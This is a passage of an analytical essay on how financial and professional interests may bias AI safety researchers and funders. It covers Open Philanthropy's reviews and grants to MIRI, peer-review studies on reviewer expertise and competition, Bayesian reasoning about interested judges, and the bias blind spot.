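Wentworth used selection to explain why the field prefers easy problems. Selection could also explain why researchers approve of the work they are paid to do, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 200 researchers are divided equally over whether safety work at AI companies is worthwhile. Sixty of the supporters and ten of the sceptics take company jobs that include equity, so supporters make up 86% of the company researchers. If 5% of these supporters and 30% of these sceptics leave each year, the figure rises to 94% after three years.

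Much of Ngo's evidence is about leaders, whose motives may be a poor guide to everyone else's. A commenter on *What just happened?* suggested that competitive fields promote people who seek power.

Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, described a process that would be motivated reasoning. He thought that most people don't knowingly accept money to do harm, but that their beliefs gradually shift until the rewarding choice seems harmless or even helpful. If he is right, company researchers should become more favourable to their employers' work after joining, and theorists should become less favourable to that work as they come to depend on grants for neglected research. No one seems to have tracked the same researchers' opinions for long enough to test this, and no public register lists which of them own company equity.

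### People who gave something up

Some researchers have acted against their apparent interests. Ngo gave up his job at DeepMind in 2020 to do conceptual research at Cambridge, when he had less money and prestige than he has now. Kulveit said that in early 2023 his group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to work through a problem, and chose not to write them up. The group then had trouble raising money and keeping people, although its funding has grown in 2026.

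Sacrifices like this are hard to count because they leave little trace. Kulveit pointed out that people get almost no credit for steps they don't take. Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Ngo admires for standing up to OpenAI, attracted attention partly because he had worked there. Someone who saw the danger earlier and never joined would have attracted much less. Another commenter added that an outsider usually can't tell a person who turned down a company job from one who could never have got it.

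## Funders who must ask rivals to judge the work

A funder who can't judge an agenda can ask an expert, but most experts either work on it or belong to a rival camp. Those who work on it have a reason to praise it, and rivals have a reason to find fault. Outsiders have neither motive, but they may not see why the problem matters.

Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, faced this problem in 2016 when it considered a grant to MIRI, and it published an unusually frank account of what it did.

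### The 2016 review of MIRI

MIRI chose five of its recent results for the review, all on agent foundations. Four were about assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to prove or disprove. The fifth was about how a computer system can reason reliably about computations like its own.

Open Philanthropy had four technical advisors: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four MIRI papers, and seven computer science professors and a graduate student reviewed the four papers between them. MIRI had not yet written up its newest result, logical induction, and asked to keep it confidential. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, assessed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and whether it would help make advanced AI safer. The staff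 and advisors then met for a day to compare their impressions.

Open Philanthropy's advisors concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress, and that its agenda had little potential to reduce the risks compared with other research Open Philanthropy might support. They were less sure about the agenda's potential than about its progress. They compared MIRI's total output to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. One paper impressed its reviewer, who thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. But the advisors strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

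Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 for one year instead.

We shouldn't read this as a quality weight of one third, because much of the case for the grant had nothing to do with the five results. MIRI had drawn attention to the alignment problem early, brought people into the field and thought about the risks differently from everyone else. Its senior staff had also spent a lot of time on the review. Open Philanthropy felt it could have justified anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and picked the figure it thought would signal its attitude most accurately.

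### The advisors' own research

All four advisors had recently co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper proposing practical research on machine learning systems, and Open Philanthropy had said it wanted to fund work on those problems. MIRI (2016) mentioned this as a promising sign when it announced the grant. The advisors were therefore comparing MIRI's agenda with a direction they had helped set out.

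Olah worked at Google Brain and Amodei at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy guessed that safety researchers would do more good at top AI labs than at MIRI, and said this was mainly an intuition it shared with its advisors. They thought safety research was most promising when closely tied to cutting-edge capabilities work. That may well be true, but it is also what we would expect people at AI labs to think.

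Open Philanthropy wanted the outside academics mainly to help it judge how much progress MIRI had made, and relied on its advisors and staff to decide whether the research was relevant. In the earlier formula, the academics' reviews bore mostly on p, the chance of success, while the estimate of r, the value of success, came from people with a competing direction. This made sense because a professor can check a theorem without knowing whether it matters for controlling a system far more capable than people. But it gave the neutral reviewers less influence over r, where rivalry could do the most damage.

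Rivalry can't explain the whole verdict, because the outsiders, who had no competing alignment agenda to protect, were unimpressed too. By MIRI's own account, reviewers thought two of the papers were unimportant and their research directions were unlikely to be productive. The outsiders may have misunderstood the work.

Christiano had collaborated with MIRI, so Open Philanthropy asked for work by newer MIRI staff, partly to keep his own projects out of the review. It also published anonymised versions of many of the reviews and let MIRI read its account before publication. These precautions addressed Christiano's possible wish to see MIRI do well, but Open Philanthropy described no similar step against a wish to see MIRI do badly.

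Christiano was the advisor most optimistic about MIRI's work, even though he had his own research direction. He had thought about these topics the longest, and Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the alignment problem more deeply than the other advisors did. His past collaboration could also have made him generous.

Open Philanthropy also had reasons to be too kind to MIRI. It considered MIRI part of the effective altruism community and thought their values were particularly well aligned, so in-group bias would have raised its opinion. The reviewers had interests and loyalties that could have biased them for or against MIRI, but we don't know how much difference these made.

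### One enthusiastic reviewer

MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had much more time for discussion than the process allowed. If that was right, Open Philanthropy could learn very little from the negative reviews.

To see why, suppose that good work leaves 80% of reviewers unimpressed and poor work leaves 95% unimpressed. If a funder starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the work is good, one unimpressed reviewer should lower this only slightly:

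0.80 / (0.80 + 0.95) ≈ 46%

An enthusiastic reviewer would be much more informative:

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 80%

MIRI had low confidence in its prediction. It came true, but that doesn't favour MIRI much, since people who knew their work was weak could have predicted the same thing. MIRI also accepted most of the criticisms as reasonable or thought they would take a longer conversation to resolve, though it argued that the reviewers had underrated two papers that led directly to logical induction. But it drafted its written comments on the reviews after Open Philanthropy had made its decision.

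In October 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. The main reason was a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction by a researcher with an outstanding reputation in machine learning and an interest in AI safety. At least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors also considered the reviewer outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's research.

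That last detail makes the review less impressive than it first seems. In the invented example, one enthusiast and nine unimpressed reviewers would give odds of

(0.20/0.05) × (0.80/0.95)⁹ ≈ 0.85

or about 46% again. The real reviewers read different papers and may have influenced each other, so we can't apply this calculation to MIRI. But a funder who keeps looking for a favourable expert is likely to find one eventually, and should take the unfavourable ones into account too.

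Open Philanthropy took its advisors' views into account and was still sceptical, but it now saw a much stronger case than before that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". A funder can reasonably bet on a small chance of a large payoff, even while expecting to lose. Open Philanthropy was also less worried that a large grant would look like an outsized endorsement, because it had by then made several other grants in the area.

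In 2019, Open Philanthropy added $2,652,500 over two years. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019), the pros and cons were much the same as before, and a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgments. Open Philanthropy gave a further $7,703,750 in 2020, bringing the total for the four general grants to about $14.6 million.

### Did anyone turn out to be right?

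MIRI announced in *2020 updates and strategy* (December 2020) that the research it had been most excited about had "largely failed". The sceptical reviewers had assessed a different programme, so this failure does not show that they were right. The failed research began in 2017 and tried to find new foundations for building AI that people could align, without relying on the usual methods of machine learning. MIRI kept most of it private. Its work on agent foundations continued, and two theoretical frameworks from related research were among the public results it found most interesting that year.

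The failure reflects less well on the 2017 grant. Open Philanthropy increased its support largely because of logical induction, but MIRI was already moving its main effort to the new programme, which no outside reviewer had praised. The grant was for general support, so MIRI was free to do this. A funder who gives general support because of a good result is relying on the organisation's judgment about what to do next.

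Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wasn't sure whether to blame how MIRI had carried out the project, the theory behind it or the difficulty of the subject. The reason matters because a flawed theory would mean MIRI had chosen badly, whereas a project with a low chance of success usually fails even when it was worth trying.

After its own setback, MIRI was as pessimistic about most other people's proposals as before. MIRI (2024) wrote that the field had made little progress compared with what was needed, "including at MIRI", and that most work either avoided the core difficulties or assumed them away. By then it was prioritizing policy and public communication over research.

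These admissions are some evidence against simple in-group bias, since MIRI's leaders held their own research to a standard that it failed. Their opinion of rival work also stayed low when MIRI's interests changed. In 2016, MIRI needed donors to think its research was better than the alternatives, but by 2024 it needed them to think no technical research would succeed in time. A consistently low opinion fits an honest belief that alignment is very hard, but it also suited MIRI's interests both times.

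The advisors' doubts about the relevance of agent foundations have held up better in one respect. They worried that deep learning might produce transformative AI before the theory became useful, and MIRI acknowledged in 2024 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. That progress doesn't show that the practical research the advisors preferred will align a system far more capable than people.

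Even people at MIRI disagree about how to judge the earlier work. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* (2025), an employee called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and credited it with ideas now foundational to discussions of agency. An employee has an obvious interest in saying this during a fundraiser, but influence on other researchers is a real achievement. Judging whether that influence makes anyone safer raises the same question about relevance that Open Philanthropy faced in 2016.

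### Experts who judge work close to their own

One funder's dealings with one organisation can't show how rivals usually behave, but economists have studied thousands of decisions about medical research. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), committees of working scientists score grant applications. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that these scientists are both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area.

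To measure this, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), an earlier version of the study, linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that assessed them. Li counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. She then compared applicants whom the same number of committee members had cited, but different numbers of permanent members, who have more influence than temporary ones. Simply comparing related and unrelated applicants would have confused bias with quality, because better scientists get more citations.

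Each additional related permanent member increased an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as improving the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation. But the committees were considerably better at identifying good research when a permanent member worked in the same area. Li judged the quality of even the rejected applications by finding papers the applicants published soon afterwards on the same topic. This worked because applicants for these large grants had often nearly finished the research before they applied.

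Treating related applicants as if they were unrelated would have removed both the reviewers' bias and the knowledge that came with it. Li estimated that this would have reduced the quality of the research NIH funded, as measured by publications and citations, by 2% to 3%. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) gives a figure of around 3% for the published study. The benefit of the reviewers' knowledge was therefore slightly larger than the harm from their bias.

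The result may not carry over to AI safety. Citations are an imperfect measure of medical research, but they come from a large field with many independent groups. In a small field, theorists mostly cite theorists, so a paper's citations could reflect the same loyalties as its reviews. Li also found a bias towards the reviewers' own area. If AI safety researchers are similar, a panel from one camp would favour that camp's work even without hostility to the others.

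A different experiment found that experts were harder on work close to their own. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) had 142 researchers at a US medical school assess 150 short proposals. Each researcher assessed 15 randomly assigned proposals without seeing the authors' names. Researchers whose expertise was closest to a proposal gave the lowest scores, 1.1 points lower on a ten-point scale than those whose expertise was furthest from it.

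Boudreau and colleagues thought this pattern was more likely to come from experts noticing more faults than from jealousy of competitors. If reviewers were protecting their own interests, the researchers expected scores to drop suddenly for the very closest proposals, or the effect to be stronger among some kinds of reviewer. Instead, scores fell steadily as proposals got closer to a reviewer's own work, with no clear differences by seniority or sex. This is reasonable evidence but not proof, since self-interest could also grow steadily with closeness.

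Reviewers also gave lower scores to the most novel proposals, so a researcher with an unusual agenda may score poorly even if none of the reviewers is a rival. Boudreau and colleagues suspected that experts misunderstand ideas far outside what they know, but couldn't rule out that very novel proposals are worse on average.

This experiment might disagree with Li's because it hid the authors' names, whereas reviewers in real funding decisions can reward people they know and respect. But Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, examined 1,450 reviews of biomedical applications in which the reviewers knew who the applicants were, and those who rated themselves as more expert still tended to be harsher. The relationship varied with the seniority of reviewers and applicants, which could mean professional networks had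 some influence.

Gallo and colleagues pointed out that Li measured whether reviewers had cited the applicant, rather than whether they studied the same topic. Reviewers who have cited an applicant know that person's work and probably value it, which may not be true of those who only study the same topic. Li also looked at committees' decisions after discussion, while the other two studies looked at individual scores.

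Christiano fits Li's pattern better, because he knew MIRI's work well and liked it more than the other advisors did. Wentworth and Soares, who have thought hard about mainstream alignment research and found many faults in it, look more like the experts in Boudreau's experiment. Their low ratings could come from knowing the subject well, even if they don't want rivals to fail.

### Reviewers who want the same prize

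Unlike these studies, *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016) deliberately made reviewers compete with the people they were judging. In this laboratory experiment, participants drew pictures, submitted them to one of several exhibitions and reviewed one another's work. In one version, everyone whose picture was accepted received a fixed payment, while in the other they had to share the money.

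The Conversation's *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*, by one of the study's researchers, describes how some of the 144 participants deliberately marked down their direct competitors. Reviewers knew when they had chosen the same exhibition as the artist. Competition made reviewers agree with each other less, and ratings from 620 outside judges indicated that it led to the rejection of more good work. It also made the pictures more varied and innovative.

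This is the clearest evidence that a stake in the outcome can change a review, because the experimenters set the stakes themselves. But marking down a picture for money is closer to cheating than to motivated reasoning. The participants also had no reason to care whether the best pictures won, whereas an alignment researcher who gets a good agenda rejected might increase the danger to everyone.

Applicants for real money behaved somewhat better. *Community review* (Graham, Landrain and colleagues, 2023) describes several rounds of grants of up to €4,000 for COVID-19 projects. In the later rounds, every team had to review at least three others before it could receive money. Applicants gave significantly lower scores than reviewers who hadn't applied, but both groups' scores had the same correlation with other people's scores (0.28).

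A funder could correct for this kind of harshness by raising all the applicants' scores by the same amount. The organisers had also removed some of the temptation to mark down other teams, which did little to help one's own because they funded every project that scored above 3.5 out of 5 instead of a fixed number of winners. But most AI safety funders have a limited budget, so money for theory may well mean less for experiments.

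| Study | Setting | How the reviewers behaved |
|---|---|---|
| Li | NIH committees that knew the applicants | Favoured related applicants but judged them more accurately |
| Boudreau and colleagues | Random assignment, names hidden | Closer experts were harsher, probably because they saw more faults |
| Gallo and colleagues | Individual reviews, names known | More expert reviewers were harsher |
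| Balietti and colleagues | Laboratory game with shared prizes | Some deliberately marked down competitors |
| Graham and colleagues | Small grants reviewed partly by applicants | Applicants were harsher but agreed with others equally well |

These results suggest funders should worry most about rivals who will personally lose money if the applicant succeeds. In other cases, a harsh expert may just be better informed, so the results don't justify discounting every rival's opinion by a standard amount.

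### What funders have at stake

Funders have interests too. Someone who has recommended a large grant may renew it to avoid admitting that it was a mistake. In 2016, Open Philanthropy wrote that it was unlikely to keep renewing MIRI's grant in two or three years' time unless it saw a stronger case for the research. It then gave much more money in 2019 and 2020, although it described the pros and cons in 2019 as basically similar. The review of logical induction had strengthened the case in the meantime, and Open Philanthropy could have stopped without much embarrassment because it had published its doubts from the start, so the later grants may not reflect a reluctance to back down.

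Critics have also raised concerns about the funder's ties to AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of its grants, has invested in Anthropic, and some of its staff have had friends there. Such ties might make it easier to believe that safety work at companies is valuable and that campaigns against those companies are unwise. Returns on the investment could also pay for more grants, so a funder might want the company to do well for unselfish reasons and still be biased. But the ties don't show that any particular decision was wrong, and people who think company research is promising would have had good reasons to form them.

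Funders also care about their reputations. Before Open Philanthropy changed its name, one critic claimed that almost none of the people who had shaped the field could still get its funding for the work they considered most important, and blamed a fear of controversy. Someone replied that the funder simply supported little technical research outside companies and had only two people to assess it. The critic also had an interest, because their own organisation was among those that could no longer get funding. The critic acknowledged that almost all of these people had received money as recently as 2022.

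All of these problems are worse when one funder dominates. In 2020, MIRI listed $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from everyone else, so 69% of its support came from a single source. If one funder has a 30% chance of wrongly dismissing a good agenda, an agenda that depends on it has a 30% chance of getting nothing. With three funders who make their mistakes independently, the chance is

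0.3³ = 2.7%

More funders would help less than this if they all consulted the same few experts.

Applicants soon learn what a dominant funder likes. One alignment researcher who had talked to grant-makers thought they based most decisions on fairly superficial features of an application, because they rarely went deeply into the technical details. Applicants can copy such features without doing better research. A theorist might start describing a project in terms of current language models, and a company researcher who wants outside money might emphasise how little anyone has done on the hard problem. Even if nobody does this, the funder's choices will favour researchers who already agree with it.

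Letting people outside the field decide might not help. Some theorists fear that government officials would know even less about alignment and would defer to whichever group of experts was largest. Others reply that public money gives researchers secure jobs where they can follow their own judgment, as it has for mathematicians in France. But the comparison is limited, because a proof is much easier to check than the relevance of an alignment agenda.

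### The limits of recusal

The usual protection against conflicts of interest is recusal, in which someone with a stake declares it and leaves the decision to others. In the process that Gallo and colleagues studied, reviewers had to declare any conflicts and sign a form, and the organisers then looked for others. Recusal works best for financial interests and personal relationships, which are fairly easy to identify. A preference for a different research agenda is harder to treat as a conflict, because every expert has preferences and many have good reasons for them.

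If Open Philanthropy had excluded everyone with a competing research direction in 2016, it would have lost all four of its technical advisors, including the one who thought most highly of MIRI. NIH can replace an excluded scientist with another who knows nearly as much, yet Li estimated that ignoring these connections would make its decisions slightly worse. A funder in a field with only a few hundred specialists would probably lose more.

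A funder can use a rival's knowledge without accepting the rival's overall rating. It could ask the rival for specific faults, let the applicant answer them before it decides, and have someone else judge the answer. Open Philanthropy did part of this, since Dewey had long conversations with MIRI's staff and the advisors did not make the final decision. MIRI's written answers would have been more useful if they had arrived before that decision.

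The same critic of Open Philanthropy says that ARC and METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, mostly avoided its money because of personal conflicts of interest. They instead took a large share of the money available from other funders, which left everyone else more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

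## What an accusation of bias can and cannot show

A funder who asks a researcher about a rival agenda has to decide how much to discount the advice because of the researcher's interest. Critics often treat an interest as grounds for rejecting a view altogether. They are making a motive charge, the claim that someone holds a view because of an interest rather than the evidence.

### The steps of the charge

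Suppose Anna, the invented theorist, lives on grants and says that safety work at AI companies is worthless. Ben replies that of course she would think so. Spelled out, his argument has four steps:

1. Anna has an interest.
2. The interest would favour this view.
3. So she probably holds the view because of the interest.
4. So the view is probably false.

Ben may be wrong about the interest, since outsiders rarely know who owns equity or who has turned down a better offer. If he is right, he still hasn't discovered much, because nearly everyone in AI safety gains or loses something from how people rate research.

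Anna's interests may also favor the opposite view. A low opinion of company work helps her get grants, but if she thought well of that work, she could take a company job with a clear conscience and probably earn more. Her stake is what she gets by keeping her view minus what she would get by changing it, and Ben has looked only at the first part.

The third step needs a comparison that accusers rarely make. For example, 60 of every 100 theorists on grants might share Anna's view, compared with 50 of every 100 similar theorists with permanent university jobs. If living on grants only ever pushes people towards the view, it accounts for 10 of the 60, and Ben would be wrong about five of every six people he accused. He would be wrong even more often if some theorists had ended up on grants because they already held the view.

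The last step is the genetic fallacy, which treats a belief's origin as proof that it is false. Suppose Anna would have called company work worthless whatever the evidence. Her opinion then gives Ben no evidence about the work, and he should return to his earlier view. To conclude from her dismissal that the work is probably valuable, he would need to believe that Anna is more likely to dismiss good work than bad.

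### Bulverism

The writer C. S. Lewis called a version of this mistake Bulverism, after an imaginary inventor, in an essay that Lewisiana, a website about his work, dates to 1941. In the passage that Worldview Bulletin quotes, the five-year-old Ezekiel Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answers, "Oh you say that because you are a man," but the father's claim is true whatever his reasons for making it. Bulver concludes that he never needs to refute anybody, because he can assume that his opponents are wrong and then explain their error.

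Lewis thought one must "show that a man is wrong" before explaining why he is wrong (reprinted in Futility Closet, 2023). If a man believes he has a large bank balance, others can find out whether this is wishful thinking only by checking his arithmetic, not by studying his psychology. If the arithmetic is wrong, his wishes may help to explain the mistake.

Lewis also noticed that Bulverists apply their method only to their opponents. A commenter on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes a later passage in which Lewis says that all beliefs have causes, and that a reason is a special kind of cause. Bulverists credit themselves with reasons but attribute their opponents' beliefs only to ordinary causes.

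Wentworth's psychological explanation of his rivals comes close to Bulverism, though he was open about taking their error for granted.

Lewis's rule works for a bank balance because anyone can add up the figures, but a donor has no comparable way to check whether agent foundations will help align a superintelligent system.

### Discounting an interested verdict

Someone who can't check an argument has to rely partly on who is making it, and can reasonably give less weight to a person with a stake in the answer. The listener is deciding how much the speaker's verdict is worth as evidence, which depends on how the speaker reached it, so discounting it is not the genetic fallacy.

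Bayes' rule shows how large the discount should be. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that an agenda is worthless. A disinterested judge calls an agenda worthless 80% of the time when it is and 10% of the time when it isn't. If this judge calls it worthless, the probability rises to

(0.80 × 0.30) / (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.70) ≈ 77%

An interested judge, who would gain if the agenda lost its funding, calls it worthless 95% of the time when it is and 60% of the time when it isn't. The same verdict from this judge gives

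(0.95 × 0.30) / (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.70) ≈ 40%

The interested judge's verdict is much weaker evidence, but it still raises the probability from 30% to 40%. That is a reason to give it some weight, but concluding from it that the agenda must be good would be Ben's mistake.

Praise, unlike criticism, is stronger evidence when it comes from an interested judge. If the disinterested judge declines to call the agenda worthless, the probability that it is worthless falls from 30% to about 9%. If the interested judge does the same, it falls to about 5%, because this judge hardly ever declines to dismiss a rival. Gietelink Oldenziel's praise for debate and interpretability was informative for the same reason.

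How much to discount an interested judge's dismissal depends on rates that nobody has measured. An interest that raises the rate of false dismissals from 10% to 60% is much more powerful than the allegiance effects in psychotherapy would lead us to expect. If the interested judge's rates were instead 85% for correct dismissals and 20% for false ones, the dismissal would raise the probability to about 65%, not far below the disinterested judge's 77%.

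### When the listener can check the reasons

If the judges give reasons as well as a verdict, the listener may be able to check some of those reasons. A critic might say that a proof has a gap, that an experiment used too few examples, or that a plan relies on an assumption its supporters never state. If the listener checks the proof and finds the gap, it doesn't matter who pointed it out.

Most reasons in alignment are only partly checkable. Suppose checking exposes a certain share of false dismissals and never rejects a correct one. The table shows how likely the agenda is to be worthless if a dismissal survives the check, again starting from a 30% probability.

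| Share of false dismissals that checking exposes | Disinterested judge | Interested judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77% | 40% |
| 50% | 87% | 58% |
| 90% | 97% | 87% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The gap between the interested and disinterested judges shrinks from 37 percentage points to 10 when checking exposes 90% of false dismissals, and it disappears if checking exposes them all. An interested judge whose reasons survive a good check (87%) is more convincing than a disinterested judge who gives no reasons (77%). So a donor should discount Soares's review of the field less than a bare statement that most alignment work is useless, because he explained what he thought was wrong with each plan and anyone can compare his account with what the plans' supporters wrote.

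Checking a critic's claims can't fully protect a listener from selective criticism. A critic with a stake in the outcome may list five real faults and leave out ten strengths, and the listener who checks will find only that each fault is real.

### An argument about income

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu run Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI and hopes eventually to automate all valuable work. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they criticised Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for supporting its case with parables and analogies, offering almost no evidence from real AI systems, and making no predictions that anyone could test before superintelligence arrives. They called this method closer to theology than to science, but warned that it would be unfair to dismiss Yudkowsky and Soares simply by calling them religious leaders.

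*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticised the book's method, and readers could check against the book whether the criticism was fair. Many people discussing the essay on a forum for effective altruists in January and February 2026 argued about money instead.

Nick Laing, who started the dispute, found the essay's arguments reasonable but had trouble reading them in good faith because the company's business is to speed up AI. He would have been more open to the same points from researchers or philosophers who didn't run such a company. But someone who already finds an argument reasonable has less need to worry about who made it. Laing's better objection was that the book does contain some meaningful evidence, such as cases of chatbots driving people to delusion.

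Yarrow Bouchard replied that the logic "cuts both ways". MIRI's leaders depend on donors who are afraid of AI, and might lose their jobs if they announced that the risk was low. Bouchard thought the incentive might even be stronger for them than for the founders of Mechanize, who could easily use their technical skills in safety research.

ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, which compiles the organisation's tax filings, shows that Yudkowsky received $599,970 in 2024 and Soares $236,614, not counting benefits. Yudkowsky's pay was $103,120 in 2014 and $188,233 in 2022, so it more than tripled between 2022 and 2024. No comparable figures are available for Mechanize, because American nonprofits have to publish their leaders' pay and private companies generally don't. A critic can therefore put an exact figure on Yudkowsky's and Soares's financial interest but can only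 guess at that of Mechanize's leaders.

These salaries don't measure what Yudkowsky and Soares would lose by changing their minds. Thomas Kwa, who once worked at MIRI, thought Yudkowsky could probably earn nearly as much elsewhere, so the financial incentive was fairly weak. Another commenter pointed out that Soares had been a software engineer at Microsoft and Google and could return to that kind of work after a few weeks of study. Even Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote the essay, thought the claim that money had influenced Yudkowsky's views was very weak, and guessed that Yudkowsky could match his salary in a job unrelated to AI risk. Others doubted that Yudkowsky's skills would transfer so easily.

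Bouchard saw that this defence would excuse almost everybody. The founders of Mechanize could also earn a comfortable living elsewhere, and so could the heads of the big AI companies, whom people routinely describe as having financial incentives.

The stakes are probably not equal, though. Kwa expected Barnett to become a billionaire if the company succeeds, and Barnett agreed that he stood to profit far more from his views than Yudkowsky did. But a small chance of a fortune may tempt people less than its expected dollar value suggests. Vasco Grilo noted that economists often assume welfare grows with the logarithm of what a person spends. Under that assumption, a 1% chance of having 100 times as much money adds 0.01 × ln 100 ≈ 0.05 to welfare, while a guaranteed doubling adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69, although the two have almost the same expected value in dollars.

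MIRI's accounts also only partly support the claim that its leaders depend on frightened donors. According to its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), MIRI received $595,907 in contributions in 2024, slightly less than it paid Yudkowsky alone, and spent about $6.5 million. It covered most of its spending from reserves, much of which came from the $25.8 million that donors gave in 2021. It could therefore have kept paying its leaders for a while without pleasing donors. But it ended the year with about $15.2 million after losing nearly $5 million, so at that rate it would need donors again within about three years.

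### What the accused replied

Barnett said the charge didn't match his experience, because he had formed his main views on AI risk before he could profit from them. He pointed to hundreds of comments and messages from 2023 onwards, well before he helped start Mechanize. Bouchard accepted this and said similar evidence supports Yudkowsky, whose core views date from about 2005, long before his salary rose.

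The timing is good evidence that neither man adopted his view for the money he now makes from it, but weaker evidence about why he still holds it. Income that arrives later can make a person slower to notice a mistake, and a company or donor may have chosen these men for what they already believed.

Barnett also argued that if he were reasoning from self-interest, he could have kept quiet or founded a self-described safety company that made AI more capable. Another commenter replied that this is evidence only against deliberate deception, because people will give up a lot to keep believing a flattering story about themselves.

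Barnett thinks friends and colleagues influence people's views on AI far more than money does. If so, the founders of Mechanize had something to lose as well. They had worked at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress, and Fortune reported that when Besiroglu announced the new company, the head of PauseAI US called him "a traitor". They may have gained other admirers by leaving, just as Yudkowsky has admirers because of his warnings.

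Michael Dickens initially defended Yudkowsky's salary by saying that a donor had requested it so that Yudkowsky could afford to announce that AI wasn't dangerous after all. Yudkowsky corrected this, explaining that he had received a single gift of cryptocurrency, which did not come through MIRI. As he understood it, the gift was partly meant to make him freer to say what he thought or change his mind.

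Yudkowsky added that he had already changed MIRI's mission twice. In 2001, he told its main funder that alignment might be a problem, although the funder had been paying for an attempt to build powerful AI as quickly as possible. In the early 2020s, he declared that technical research wouldn't be finished in time. He concluded that he probably wouldn't lose his job if he changed the mission a third time.

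The first change is evidence of independence, because he risked losing his main source of money. But both times he became more worried about AI, so his history doesn't show whether donors would keep supporting him if he became less worried.

Neither charge gets past the third step. Nobody in the discussion showed that anyone's views had changed when their income did. Bouchard made the charge against MIRI only to show how easy it was to make, and didn't claim that money had biased either side. At most, the facts justify discounting the founders' unsupported opinions somewhat more, since the founders probably have more at stake.

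### A motive for every opinion

Accusers can usually find a motive whichever view a person holds. If an AI company warns of catastrophe, critics say it wants its products to sound powerful. If it plays the danger down, they say it wants to avoid regulation. Each explanation sounds plausible, but someone who would have accepted either one learns nothing about the company from its statements.

The same problem affects charges between camps, because both sides have interests. Suppose the interested critic in the earlier example is matched by a supporter who calls the agenda worthwhile 95% of the time when it is and 60% of the time when it isn't. The critic's verdict multiplies the odds that the agenda is worthless by 0.95/0.60, and the supporter's by 0.60/0.95. These cancel, so a listener who hears both is back at 30% and has to look at the arguments.

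A motive explains more when it predicts something otherwise surprising. In the caffeine study, Kunda used motive to predict which readers would doubt the warning. Ngo's allegations against people who joined AI companies would be stronger if he had said beforehand how they would act if they were sincere.

A record of deception is also a better reason for distrust than a vested interest alone. Laing compared companies that speed up AI to tobacco companies, whose claims he thought people could dismiss because of the companies' motives. Bouchard answered that tobacco companies have a well-documented history of misleading the public, and that experts agree their product is harmful. Neither is true of everyone who works to make AI more capable, a group that includes most experts on the technology.

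### Seeing bias in other people

People detect bias more easily in others than in themselves. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named this the bias blind spot in 2002. They described several common biases to Stanford students and asked how much each affected them and other people. The students thought they were less biased than the average American, and a second group thought they were less biased than their classmates. Travellers at an airport gave similar answers about their fellow travellers. The people who compared themselves with their own group can't all have been right, since a group's members can't on average be less biased than the group's average.

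In another of their studies, people rated their own personalities and then read that most people rate themselves too favourably. Most of them still insisted their ratings had been accurate or even too modest.

Pronin and her colleagues thought people see more bias in others than in themselves because they judge the two by different evidence. To check themselves for bias, people examine their own thoughts and find no sign of it, because bias mostly works without their noticing. They can't examine anyone else's thoughts, so they look at behaviour and incentives. A theorist knows how carefully she has thought about company research, but when a company researcher disagrees with her, she mainly notices the researcher's equity, while the researcher notices her grants.

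Barnett's appeal to his own experience is weak evidence, but his dated comments are much better evidence because other people can read them. Yudkowsky's account of how he changed MIRI's mission is also better evidence to the extent that documents from the time support it.

Intelligence doesn't seem to help people see their own biases. In 2012, Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich found that people with greater cognitive ability had blind spots at least as large as everyone else's. People who admitted to being as biased as others were no better at avoiding the biases. The three psychologists didn't study AI safety researchers, but nothing in their results suggests that experts would be an exception.

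A charge of bias can therefore be motivated too. It lets a researcher dismiss an unwelcome criticism without answering it, and the blind spot makes the charge feel fair. Suppose an ally and a rival are equally biased, both with the interested judge's rates, and both call an agenda worthless. A listener who treats the ally as disinterested and the rival as interested will put the probability that the agenda is worthless at 77% after hearing the ally and 40% after hearing the rival. The listener has applied Bayes' rule correctly both times, and the estimates differ only because the listener was more suspicious of the rival.

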